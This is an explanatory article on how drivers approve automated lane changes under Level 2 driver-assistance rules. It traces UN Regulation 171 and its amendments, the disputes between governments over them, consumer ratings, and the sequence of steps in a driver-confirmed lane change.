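# Driver approval of automated manoeuvres in assisted driving: rules, attention and workload

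## What it means for a driver to approve a manoeuvre

In assisted driving, driver approval is the step at which the driver agrees to a lane change or turn that the car's software has proposed and will carry out. It matters in cars whose driver assistance both steers and controls speed, while the driver must keep watching the road and stays legally responsible. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of the research, includes Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise among its examples of such systems.

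The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Sixty-one contracting parties apply the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It calls the systems it covers Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). A manufacturer has to meet its requirements to get a vehicle type approved, and several of them concern who decides on a manoeuvre.

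### Overtaking a lorry, three ways

A driver is on a motorway with the car's assistance system running and has set a speed of 120 km/h. A lorry ahead is doing 85 km/h, so the system has slowed the car to follow it at a steady distance. The overtaking lane is free.

In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, such as overtaking a lorry, the driver decides to change lanes, looks in the mirror, judges the gap and pushes the indicator stalk. The system acts only after the driver pushes the stalk, checking with its own sensors that the lane is clear and then steering the car across. UNECE requires an explicit command from the driver, with no prior request from the system.

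In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the software determines when to propose the manoeuvre. For example, when it detects that a lorry ahead is travelling well below the car's set speed and that there is room to pass, it displays a message proposing to overtake, perhaps with a chime or a vibration. This message is the confirmation prompt. The driver checks the road and approves with whatever control the manufacturer has provided, and the car then pulls out. If the driver misses the prompt, or prefers to wait because a motorcycle is approaching fast, the car stays behind the lorry.

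In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the display announces that the car is about to overtake, the indicator starts, and shortly afterwards the car moves out unless the driver cancels. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), the draft of the regulation's first numbered revision, calls for this notice at least three seconds ahead, where possible. It also requires that the driver have enough time to reject the manoeuvre and an easy way of doing so. The time between the notice and the manoeuvre is a veto window, in which doing nothing counts as consent.

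When the driver is attentive, all three cars follow the same path past the lorry. When the driver is inattentive, a car with a driver-initiated or driver-confirmed system stays in lane, but one with a system-initiated system overtakes unless its driver monitoring (the sensors that estimate whether someone is attending to the road) detects this and holds the manoeuvre back.

Approval is also weaker than a command. It only permits the system to go ahead, and UNECE bars the system from starting even a confirmed manoeuvre if something obstructs the target lane or the reason for moving has gone. If the lorry turns off at an exit just after the driver says yes, the car should stay in its lane. Approval also differs from an override, which the driver can use in all three cases and at any moment, including halfway across the lane marking. The driver can override the system by braking or turning the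 wheel, and the force needed to overcome its steering may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

### Level 2, and why the driver stays responsible

The standards body SAE (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its document J3016. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both at once, and the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards the car handles the whole driving task, though at Level 3 it does so only in certain conditions and with a driver ready to step in.

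All three ways of passing the lorry are Level 2, though a car that initiates an overtake itself can easily be mistaken for a self-driving one. The Department for Transport warns that labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" can confuse people about what the technology can do and what the driver has to do.

UNECE concludes that the driver keeps full responsibility for control when using a DCAS, because the system handles common situations but may fail to recognise others, so someone has to be watching. A DCAS does not have to meet the requirement for automated driving systems (Level 3 or above), which must be able to manage every situation reasonably expected in the conditions they were designed for.

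The driver is responsible for the overtaking whether they pushed the stalk, confirmed the manoeuvre or sat still. The regulation governs what manufacturers build and sets no requirements for drivers, so national law determines a driver's liability after a crash. In Britain, the driver's liability is also unaffected, as the Department for Transport describes system-initiated manoeuvres as a rise in automation with liability unchanged.

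Responsibility for knowing the traffic rules does shift, though. Suppose there is a no-overtaking sign beside the lorry. When the driver initiates the manoeuvre, the driver must spot the sign, and the system assists without ensuring that the manoeuvre is legal. When the system proposes the manoeuvre, UNECE expects it to aim not to propose anything that breaks the rules, and when the system initiates one, its design must follow them. UNECE also accepts that full compliance may not be possible for driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres, because rules vary so much between countries, and it considers the driver's continued involvement to compensate for this. A driver who approves a lane change is therefore also responsible for catching breaches of local law that the system misses.

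### Steering and deciding

UNECE divides driving into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions are the basic control actions of steering, braking and accelerating. Tactical functions involve planning and choosing manoeuvres as the traffic changes. For example, keeping a steady distance behind a lorry is operational, while deciding whether and when to overtake it is tactical.

The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of trajectory that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel and so may bring it into interaction with other road users. Slowing down behind a lorry is not a manoeuvre, nor is drifting slightly to one side within the lane. Several movements can count as one manoeuvre if they follow closely on each other and serve one tactical goal, such as changing lane to get through a junction. Separate movements along a navigation route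 do not count as one manoeuvre, so a driver cannot approve a whole journey at the outset by accepting the route. Whether pulling out to pass the lorry and moving back in is one manoeuvre or two seems to depend on how long the car stays in the other lane.

Driver approval applies to tactical decisions. No one expects a driver to consent to each small steering correction, and a system that required this would be unusable. Speed control comes closest to an exception. UNECE allows but does not require manufacturers to add a step in which the driver confirms or rejects a change in the car's maximum speed, for instance when the speed limit changes. In all three overtakings, the system does the operational work, but who does the tactical work differs. In the driver-confirmed case, the system and the driver share the tactical work, with the software proposing the manoeuvre and the driver deciding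 whether it goes ahead.

The regulation's definition of tactical functions does not quite fit its description of the system. The 2024 text puts only the driver "in charge" of dynamic control, which covers both operational and tactical functions, while the system provides assistance. The revised version, in force since September 2025, omits that sentence. In its Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the system assists the driver by carrying out operational and tactical functions itself. But tactical functions are still defined as the planning of manoeuvres by the driver, which excludes overtaking planned by the system. The drafters seem to have left this mismatch in place, perhaps because the driver's responsibility does not depend on it.

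### Approval and veto on the scale of automation

Human-factors researchers described such arrangements long before cars could change lanes by themselves. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the human. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised version in 2000. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels. Four from the middle of the scale are relevant to the lorry.

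| Level (of ten) | The computer's part | Behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The display recommends overtaking; the driver has to do it |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Driver-confirmed manoeuvre |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | System-initiated manoeuvre with a veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The car pulls out and the message follows |

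Approval and veto are thus only one level apart, but if the driver does nothing, the car goes ahead under veto and not under approval. Level 6 is an imperfect fit because a driver who lets the veto window pass can still override the car while it is changing lanes.

Driver-initiated manoeuvres are harder to place on a single scale, because the driver decides and the machine carries out the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Every version of our lorry highly automates carrying out the action, and the argument over approval is about choosing it.

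The scale ranks authority but does not measure attention. A driver who confirms every prompt without looking up may have less real control than one who watches closely and occasionally vetoes a manoeuvre.

### Workload and distraction

Workload is the effort a driver puts into driving and supervising the system. When it is too high, as it can be at an unfamiliar junction in heavy rain, the driver starts to miss things. Reducing workload helps only up to a point, because a driver with too little to do becomes less alert and reacts more slowly. This state is called underload, and it may affect someone who has followed the same lorry for forty minutes with the system running.

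Distraction is attention drawn away from what safe driving needs at that moment. It is visual when drivers look away from the road, manual when they take a hand off the controls to do something else, and cognitive when they think about something other than driving, which can happen even while they are looking straight ahead.

A confirmation prompt can require the driver to look, think and use a hand at the same time. Not all of this is distraction, since looking in the mirror before approving is part of changing lane safely. It is less clear that reading a line of text on the instrument panel is. The 2024 UNECE text requires the prompt to include a visual signal, which a manufacturer may well put on the instrument panel. But when the system judges whether the driver is looking away from the road, it does not count the dashboard and instrument panel as areas relevant to driving. The system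 can therefore treat a glance at the prompt as a glance away, though the glance would have to last some seconds before the system gave a warning.

### Relief, supervision and the dispute over approval

In its introduction to the regulation, UNECE sets out two purposes for DCAS. The first is to increase comfort and reduce the driver's workload "by actively stabilising or manoeuvring the vehicle" (paragraph 2). The second is supervision, for which paragraph 11 requires systems that keep the driver engaged, check for that engagement and respond when it lapses.

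The two purposes were in tension before anyone thought of confirmation prompts, because a system that relieves the driver well also weakens the supervision its safety depends on. Paragraph 10 contains the admission that the better a system works, the more likely the driver is to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it over time, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

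To approve the overtaking sensibly, the driver has to look in the mirror, judge the gap and think about what the lorry may do. These checks are most of the work of overtaking, so the system relieves the driver only of turning the wheel, and it adds a message to read and a control to press. Defenders of approval can answer that a supervising driver should be making those checks anyway, whoever starts the manoeuvre, so the prompt adds only the reading and the pressing. How much work approval adds therefore depends on how well the driver is already supervising. It adds little for someone who supervises as the rules intend and much more for someone who has become lax, though that driver should have been making the extra effort already.

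The disagreement about supervision is more fundamental, because asking for approval might improve it or weaken it. UNECE acknowledges that present systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. A request for a decision at least gives the driver something to think about, and if the driver doesn't answer, the car stays safely in its lane. But drivers who approve fifty manoeuvres without incident may stop looking before they approve the next one. They may also start to pay attention only when prompted and relax in between. The first revision was evidently drafted with some of this risk in mind. Under the UNECE proposal, confirmation is not enough, and the system should also have detected the driver looking where the manoeuvre requires before it begins.

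Research on existing Level 2 systems does not clearly support either side. The Department for Transport review, which covers 59 academic studies published since 2017, found lower attention and vigilance with Level 2 systems than in manual driving, but mixed results on workload and engagement. It suggests that more proactive systems might reduce drivers' errors but also make drivers more passive. It also cautions policymakers against relying too heavily on these studies when they judge DCAS and system-initiated manoeuvres. That caution seems right here, because lower attention under Level 2 in general does not show whether a prompt before each lane change would raise it.

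Governments had the same argument in January 2026, when a UNECE working party considered a second revision that extends system-initiated manoeuvres beyond motorways. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver monitoring but objected that the new freedoms might bring DCAS too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each revision was meant to add uses, not to repair deficiencies in the one before. This did not quite answer the question, and the working party's chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the contracting parties to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty underlying the regulation,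 adopted the revision that June.

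## Where the rules require approval and where they have dropped it

Under the UN rules in force in October 2026, a driver-assistance system may change lanes without the driver's approval only on a highway, and only while it requires the driver's hands on the wheel. Elsewhere, the driver has to command or confirm each manoeuvre. The revision that the contracting parties adopted in June 2026 loosens both conditions, probably from late January 2027. The original rules were much stricter and required the driver to operate the indicator for every assisted lane change.

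### The indicator as a command

Before Regulation 171, lane-change assistance came under UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment. Regulation 79 sorts automatic steering functions into lettered categories. Category C corresponds closely to the driver-initiated way of passing the lorry, Category D to the driver-confirmed way and Category E to the system-initiated way. Once switched on, a Category E function could keep making such manoeuvres for extended periods.

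Regulation 79 set technical requirements for Category C but only defined Categories D and E. Manufacturers therefore could not get approval under it for a car that proposed lane changes or one that made them on its own.

In Category C, the driver commands the manoeuvre by deliberately switching on the indicator, with hands on the wheel. The function works only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists, physically separate opposing traffic and have at least two lanes in the direction of travel. A driver who has decided to pass a lorry has to indicate anyway, so giving the command adds almost no work.

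UNECE wrote Regulation 171 for systems that go beyond these limits, and it calls the lack of rules for them a "regulatory gap". Regulation 171 sets more general requirements than Regulation 79, which has specific ones for each use. Under Regulation 171, national authorities audit the manufacturer's documents and test the car on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to monitor how the system performs after sale. Manufacturers can still get a lane-change function approved under Regulation 79, and it then stays outside Regulation 171 unless they declare it part of a DCAS.

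### What the original Regulation 171 allowed

The original version of Regulation 171 came into force on 22 September 2024. Its general clause on manoeuvres requires that the system has not detected that the driver is disengaged, and that the driver has commanded the manoeuvre, acknowledged the system's intention or received enough notice to react. Taken alone, that clause permits all three kinds of manoeuvre. But UNECE printed only the word "Reserved", a placeholder for later text, under the headings for system-initiated manoeuvres and system-initiated lane changes, where the detailed requirements should be.

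The original version allowed driver-commanded and driver-confirmed manoeuvres on far more roads than Regulation 79 had. It covers turns at junctions, roundabouts, steering around an obstruction such as a parked car, and leaving or arriving at a parking place. On roads with pedestrians and cyclists, the system may change lanes only if it can avoid creating a risk of collision with them. It may never change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, but it may briefly cross into one to get round an obstruction if it can confirm there is enough space and time.

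Approval is more burdensome in towns than on motorways. On a motorway, the driver might approve a lane change every few minutes. On a route across a town with ten separate turns, the driver must give ten commands or confirmations in a much shorter time, unless some of the turns are close enough together to count as one manoeuvre. The requirement is the same in both places, but in town the driver has to meet it when there is already the most to watch.

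The original version also requires the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. Above 10 km/h, the system must issue a hands-on request once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for more than five seconds. It may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. A driver with no hands on the wheel counts as disengaged, so the system may not begin even a manoeuvre the driver has confirmed until a hand is back. If the system temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking, the car must stay in its lane.

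Lane changes during an emergency stop do not need the driver's approval. When a driver ignores every warning, the system must bring the car to a safe stop. If the car can perform driver-confirmed lane changes, it must also be able to change lanes during such a stop on a highway, moving towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is safe. The driver may have collapsed and be unable to confirm anything, and stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than leaving it. This requirement applied even in the version of the rules that required approval for lane changes in ordinary driving.

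Forming a corridor for emergency vehicles is harder to classify. Some countries require drivers in a traffic jam to move aside for this purpose, and a system may do so where national law requires and allows it. The car may partly leave its lane, which fits the regulation's definition of a manoeuvre, but UNECE put the provision under positioning in the lane and added no separate step for the driver's consent.

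### Why the original version lost its references to system-initiated manoeuvres

The placeholders for system-initiated manoeuvres, marked "Reserved", soon caused trouble because they could be read in two ways. Besides the general clause, the original version contained a rule on giving notice of such manoeuvres and a row for system-initiated lane changes in the form where manufacturers declare their system's capabilities. A manufacturer could have argued that "Reserved" meant no extra requirements, so a car that gave the driver sufficient notice already complied, but an authority could have replied that without detailed requirements there was nothing to approve.

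Such a difference in reading would have mattered beyond one country, because the treaty behind the regulation provides for "reciprocal recognition" of approvals, as its full title shows in a notice from the United Nations (2025). If one authority had accepted the generous reading, its approval could have led to acceptance in other countries that apply the regulation, including those that read the text more strictly.

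The contracting parties settled the matter with a supplement, a smaller amendment that leaves the series number unchanged. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), it was meant to reduce the risk of misinterpretation, because the task force drafting the regulation had not yet proposed the approval of system-initiated manoeuvres. That explanation makes sense only for the original version, since the 01 series already allowed them. The 41 parties present that apply the regulation all voted in favour, probably in November 2025. The United Nations treaty register lists further amendments to the regulation on 4 June 2026, a date that fits this supplement.

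Removing these references seems to have taken more than one attempt. A later draft that GlobalAutoRegs summarises deletes another from the paragraph listing the information the system must give the driver. The deletions took away no freedom that the drafters had meant to give, but they do mean that a car approved only under the original version has no basis in that text for starting an ordinary manoeuvre on its own.

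### The 01 series: hands off or no approval, but not both

The 01 series came into force on 26 September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it is meant to allow systems that initiate manoeuvres themselves, operate without hands-on requests, or do both. A manufacturer can offer both features in one car, but the car can't use them at the same time.

Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) sets out the permitted combinations of hands-off driving and driver approval in a briefing paper, *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025). Drivers may now take their hands off the wheel while the car keeps its lane, but only on highways. They may also keep them off during a lane change there if they command or approve it. The system may start a lane change by itself only on highways and only if the driver's hands are on the wheel.

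UNECE lets the system initiate a manoeuvre only when the vehicle is on a highway, including the merging lanes, and the system has not suspended hands-on requests. It defines a highway as a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with opposing traffic physically separated. For manoeuvres that the driver commands or confirms, UNECE added a sentence allowing the system to disregard the absence of hands on the wheel while it is suspending those requests. Without that sentence, a driver with hands off the wheel would still count as disengaged, and the car could not change lanes at all.

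In the lorry example, a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to approve the overtaking, while a driver who is holding the wheel may let the car begin it without asking. Answering the request or holding the wheel gives the system some evidence that the driver is involved.

The time a driver needs to take hold of the wheel is another plausible reason for accepting hands on the wheel in place of approval, though UNECE does not give it. When the system has suspended hands-on requests, UNECE requires manufacturers to assume that a driver needs at least one second to respond to an urgent alert and take hold of the wheel, unless they can show that other measures keep the car controllable. At 120 km/h the car covers about 33 metres in that second. A driver who has decided on the lane change at least knows where the car is going, but if the system decides while the driver's hands are off the wheel,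 the driver may have to both take hold of it and work out what the car is doing.

Another paragraph in the 01 series describes what a system should do off the highway "if" system-initiated manoeuvres can be active there, and one of the permitted responses is to perform such a manoeuvre. The highway restriction makes that situation impossible, so the drafters were apparently already thinking beyond highways. The paragraph looks like either preparation for the next revision or a remnant of a broader draft.

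New rules do not apply to every car immediately. In Japan, MLIT planned to bring the 01 series into national law in September 2025, but to apply it to new models only from September 2029 and to models already in production from September 2031. Cars built to different versions of the rules will be on the road together for years, and two that seem alike to their owners may differ in whether they require the driver's approval before changing lanes.

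### The 02 series and the vote of June 2026

According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, the 02 series lets a system initiate manoeuvres while it is withholding hands-on requests, and also covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways. It strengthens driver monitoring and adds requirements for keeping the car controllable in complex situations. It also clarifies that a DCAS may operate only when a driver is in control.

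A task force on driver assistance drafted the proposal. GRVA, the UNECE working party for automated and connected vehicles, adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). GlobalAutoRegs reports that AC.1, the administrative committee in WP.29 through which the parties to the 1958 Agreement vote, adopted the 02 series in June 2026.

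An amendment is adopted by a qualified majority of the parties present and voting, and it then takes effect unless a blocking minority objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). The Commission also says that a Council decision sets the European Union's position before each session, so one member state's reservations may never appear as a vote against. The 02 series will probably take effect on 28 January 2027, the date GlobalAutoRegs lists as scheduled for most of the amendments in the current round. Until then, the 01 series is the most permissive version in force.

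The table sets out who may start a manoeuvre in normal driving. It leaves out emergency stops for unresponsive drivers.

| Version | Who may start the manoeuvre | Roads | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, Category C | The driver, with the indicator | Highways with at least two lanes in the direction of travel | On |
| Regulation 171, original version (in force 22 September 2024) | The driver, by commanding or confirming | Highways and other roads | On |
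| 01 series (in force 26 September 2025) | The driver, by commanding or confirming | Highways and other roads | On; may be off on highways |
| 01 series | The system, after giving notice | Highways, including merging lanes | On |
| 02 series (adopted June 2026, not yet in force) | The driver, by commanding or confirming | Highways and other roads | On; may be off where the system may withhold hands-on requests |
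| 02 series | The system, after giving notice | Highways and other roads | On; may be off where the system may withhold hands-on requests |

No version of the rules forbids manufacturers from asking for the driver's approval, and under the 02 series some may still prefer to ask before every lane change. The revisions have made approval a design choice rather than a condition for selling the car, within limits that have widened each time. The 02 series also allows system-initiated manoeuvres during hands-off driving, but separate conditions determine where hands-off driving is permitted.

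### Objections from Norway and China

The dispute in GRVA was mainly about how far Level 2 should go and what evidence should come first. Norway was concerned that DCAS might come too close to automated driving, and its representative named the extension of both hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, the combination in the last row of the table. Hands-off driving alone still leaves the driver to decide on manoeuvres, and system-initiated manoeuvres alone still leave the driver to steer. With both, the driver of an overtaking car only has to watch, unless something goes wrong.

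The reservation became more relevant in June 2026, when the session that adopted the 02 series also adopted rules for cars that drive themselves. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that those rules take effect in January 2027 and require audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording. The 02 series also requires manufacturers to have safety management and to monitor cars in use. Manufacturers' duties under the two sets of rules have therefore become more alike, as has the behaviour of the cars. But a DCAS still relies on its driver to handle what it cannot, and that driver may have had no task for half an hour.

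Those who favour the extension can reply that a separate regulation for self-driving cars makes the boundary clearer. A manufacturer that wants to let the driver stop watching the road can now do so legally if it meets that regulation's requirements. This answers a worry about legal categories but does less to address Norway's concern, because drivers respond to what the car does and few know which regulation it was approved under.

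China, which was following the regulation closely while developing its own standard, queried how often the regulation was changing. Its representative also asked whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys, or set up feedback on safety, before adopting the amendments, and Norway's representative echoed this question. The task force chair, a representative of the Russian Federation, spoke only of added uses in reply. The chair of GRVA said that the regulation, like all those GRVA oversees, was expected to improve safety.

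UNECE had already conceded part of China's point in an introductory paragraph to the 01 series, which states that the regulation is based on current technology and on data from a limited number of vehicles on the market, and that it remains under continuous review as monitoring provides more data. The parties adopted the 02 series about nine months after the 01 series came into force, so few cars can have driven far by then under the permissions that the new version extends.

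Under the original version, manufacturers report at least once a year on crashes they know of that involved airbag deployment or an injury needing medical help. They also report the distance driven with the system, how often it had to act because a driver did not respond, how often it switched itself off, and how much of the distance was driven with a set speed above the limit. These figures do not separate manoeuvres that drivers commanded from those they confirmed, and manufacturers need not count the proposals that drivers refused or never noticed.

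Authorities can agree with a manufacturer on additional information. Without it, the annual figures could show that a system is having too many crashes, but would give little indication of whether asking the driver for approval prevents any. To find out, an authority would need to compare similar cars on similar roads, some asking for approval and others not, and know how often drivers stopped a bad manoeuvre in each group. Such figures could have been collected before the move from the 01 to the 02 series, but the GRVA chair instead issued an open invitation for data, which made supplying it voluntary.

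### What counts as a highway

The 01 series permits hands-off driving only on highways. This excludes the fast, divided roads in many countries that resemble motorways but do not ban pedestrians or cyclists. Draft amendments would add a category of "highway-like road". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the definition includes at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing directions, and no level crossings, pedestrian crossings or road junctions on the same level. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the system could withhold hands-on requests on these roads at up to 130 km/h.

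The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the reactions in May 2026. An expert from CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, presented the task force's work and asked GRVA for guidance on bringing the concept into the 01 series. China's expert said the concept was incompatible with China's road classification system. France's expert understood it to be meant only for the 02 series, and Norway's expert asked what it would do for safety. GRVA then adopted the amended draft and submitted it for a vote in November 2026.

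This amendment changes when drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, but not the rules on approval. Under the 01 series, drivers would spend more time with their hands off the wheel but would still have to command or confirm each lane change, because the system is not allowed to start manoeuvres on its own while hands-on requests are suspended. On such roads, the approval prompt would become the main time the system requires the driver to act.

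The suppliers' association CLEPA also submitted three proposals to clarify the 02 series at a task force meeting in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the task force left them for a later supplement. The task force has since asked for feedback from those applying the regulation and plans to pause until it receives concrete proposals. After three versions in quick succession, a pause would give authorities some experience to judge by, if manufacturers and governments use it to gather the data that China asked about.

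Some pending changes would tighten the rules for manoeuvres that the driver approves. In the 01 series, manufacturers must describe what a car will do if the driver stops paying attention during a manoeuvre that the system initiated. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would add a similar duty to the original version's general rules for manoeuvres, so that it also covers manoeuvres the driver has commanded or confirmed. That seems sensible, since a driver who approves a lane change can look away a second later.

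### The United States, Euro NCAP and China

The United States has no UN-style type approval. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, none of which requires a driver to approve an automated lane change, so manufacturers decide whether to require the driver's approval. The federal safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a defect, and it requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. In 2019 Tesla began to let American drivers switch off the confirmation step for lane changes that its navigation software proposed. At the time, Regulation 79 had no provision for such a feature in countries that applied it.

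The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is pressing to keep the driver's approval. In March 2024 it published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation, the features that discourage misuse and inattention. One criterion is that the driver must initiate or confirm every automated lane change. A related one is whether adaptive cruise control waits for the driver after a long stop. IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems poor and only one acceptable.

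The IIHS criterion accepts both driver-initiated and driver-confirmed manoeuvres but marks down system-initiated ones. This is close to the original Regulation 171, except that a manufacturer may disregard the criterion and accept a lower rating. A car that makes full use of the new permissions in the UN's 02 series would lose credit in the IIHS ratings.

When Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme known for its crash tests, began grading highway assistance in 2020, it weighed how much a system helps the driver against how well it keeps the driver engaged, so strong assistance could not make up for weak engagement. The Tesla Model 3 received only a "Moderate" grade that year despite high marks for assistance, because it did poorly on engagement. Under this approach, Euro NCAP judges a confirmation prompt as part of the whole design, whereas IIHS treats the driver's decision as a safeguard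 in its own right.

China published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, and its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national standard was still in development. China's objection to the "highway-like" category suggests that even a standard modelled on the UN rules would have to define for itself the roads where the car may start a manoeuvre without the driver's prior approval.

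## What happens between the proposal and the lane change

A driver-confirmed lane change takes roughly ten seconds from the prompt until the car is steady in its new lane. Traffic keeps moving meanwhile, so the gap changes between the system's proposal and the driver's approval, and it may be smaller by the time the car moves into it. Regulation 171 specifies the length of some of these intervals, but not how long drivers have to respond.

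### Finding a reason and a gap

The system needs what UNECE calls a "justifiable reason" before it proposes anything. Behind the lorry, the reason is that the car is doing 85 km/h when the driver asked for 120. In other cases, it may be an exit on the navigation route. The system also has to find room. It may not propose crossing a line that traffic may not cross, or a manoeuvre that, according to its own data, would force other road users to brake or swerve unreasonably.

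When the car starts to cross the line, UNECE requires a minimum gap to any vehicle approaching from behind in the overtaking lane. The gap should be long enough that the driver behind does not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It should also never be shorter than the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second.

The rule also allows for a reaction time before that braking begins. This is 0.4 seconds if the system had the full width of the approaching vehicle in view for at least a second while the car drifted towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The one-second difference suggests that the drafters counted the drift as a warning to the driver behind.

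If the car changing lanes holds its speed, the minimum gap follows from these figures:

gap = (speed difference × reaction time) + (speed difference² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²)) + (own speed × 1 s)

For a car at 130 km/h with another approaching at 180 km/h, the three terms are 5.6, 32.2 and 36.1 metres, a total of about 74 metres. With the longer reaction time, the minimum is about 88 metres. In a driver-confirmed lane change, the system must also aim not to make the approaching vehicle brake at all unless the traffic makes it necessary, so it should normally look for more room than the minimum.

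Rear sensors have a limited range. If the system detects nothing behind, it has to assume that a vehicle is at the edge of that range, driving at the speed limit plus 10 per cent or at 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a German motorway without a speed limit, this assumed speed can be too low. If the car is doing 130 km/h, the assumed vehicle is not gaining on it, but a real one might be doing 180 km/h. A driver who looks in the mirror may notice that vehicle before the sensors detect it, and the approval then adds information that the system lacks.

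### Noticing the prompt and checking the road

Once the system has a reason to change lanes and a gap to move into, it displays the prompt. The 2024 text requires a visual signal and leaves sound and vibration to the manufacturer. The 01 series instead requires a specific signal or combination of signals. One prompt can cover several connected manoeuvres, provided the driver can understand the combination.

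A driver who is watching a merging van can easily miss a silent message. Missing a proposal to overtake a lorry only delays the driver a little, but it matters more when the lane change is for an exit, because the driver then either misses the exit or changes lanes late and in a hurry. The system may propose the manoeuvre again, and UNECE's requirements for driver-confirmed manoeuvres do not limit how soon or how often. Other messages can also interfere with a proposal, so the system has to rank its messages by urgency. A collision warning, for example, should take priority over a proposal to overtake.

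A driver who notices the prompt has to make the same checks as before any lane change, looking in the interior mirror, in the door mirror and over the shoulder into the blind spot, the area beside the car that the mirrors do not show. Each check briefly takes the driver's eyes off the road ahead. The system can help by reminding the driver, and UNECE gives checking the mirrors as an example of an action the system should request when needed. The hardest thing to judge is how fast the cars behind are approaching, because a driver can see where a car is in a single glance but can tell little about its speed.

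The traffic may change during these checks. If a faster car pulls into the overtaking lane while the driver is looking over the shoulder, the system should withdraw its proposal, and the driver looks back to find the message gone. When the system suppresses a "lane change procedure", UNECE requires it to inform the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. But the regulation defines the procedure as beginning when the indicator comes on, so this rule does not clearly cover a proposal that the system drops before the driver answers. The general requirement for unambiguous and timely messages still applies. A sound would be a good way to meet it, since a driver who is checking the road is not looking at the display.

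### Stalk, button and steering wheel

UNECE's general rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres do not specify which control the driver must use to give approval. UNECE requires controls dedicated to the assistance system to be clearly identifiable and distinguishable, but says this does not prohibit controls with several functions. A manufacturer may therefore use the indicator stalk.

The turn-signal stalk is the obvious choice for approving a proposal because drivers already push it to change lanes. Tesla used it in the United States for the lane changes that its navigation software proposed. The drawback is that the same push approves a lane change while a proposal is on the display and commands one at any other time.

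If the system withdraws its proposal and the driver pushes the stalk half a second later, the driver believes they are accepting a proposal from a system that has just checked the gap, but the system may treat the push as a new command. In that case, it would still have to check that the lane change was safe, but it would no longer have to aim to avoid making the approaching vehicle brake, or to consider whether the manoeuvre was legal, because those duties do not apply to driver-initiated lane changes. The driver would have taken on more responsibility for the decision without knowing it.

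A steering wheel button with no other function avoids this problem. Nissan chose a switch for ProPILOT 2.0, which it launched in Japan in 2019. When the system proposes to overtake, the driver puts both hands on the wheel and presses the switch to agree. But the driver has to learn where the button is and find it by touch among the buttons for speed, phone and music.

A manufacturer could also accept a light turn of the steering wheel towards the new lane. The driver would already be holding the wheel when the car moved. But under UNECE's rules, steering by the driver overrides the system's steering, although the system may allow small corrections, for instance to avoid a pothole. The system would therefore have to distinguish an approving nudge from both a small correction and an override. A driver who turned the wheel too far would start moving the car across before the system had repeated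 its checks. Some newer designs accept a glance at the door mirror instead of a hand movement.

### From approval to the new lane

After the driver approves, the system rechecks the target lane and the reason for moving before the car moves sideways. The system must also be able to drive steadily in the target lane, and that lane must be within the limits of what it can handle. It should predict that the lane change will finish before the car comes to a standstill, unless the car has to stop for safe navigation or to give way.

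The 2024 text forbids the system to start a manoeuvre unless these conditions hold, but the 01 series only requires it to "aim" not to. UNECE uses that word for requirements that a system should generally meet but may not be able to meet in every circumstance. The 01 series still strictly forbids the system to start a manoeuvre when it detects a risk of collision in the car's path.

The 01 series requires the driver to look within an adequate period before the manoeuvre starts, and here too UNECE does not specify the number of seconds.

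If the conditions hold, the lane change procedure has five steps:

1. The indicator comes on.
2. The car moves sideways towards the edge of its lane.
3. The car crosses the line. This step starts when the front tyre nearest the line crosses its outside edge, and it ends when the rear wheels are fully across.
4. The car settles into a stable position in the new lane.
5. The indicator goes off.

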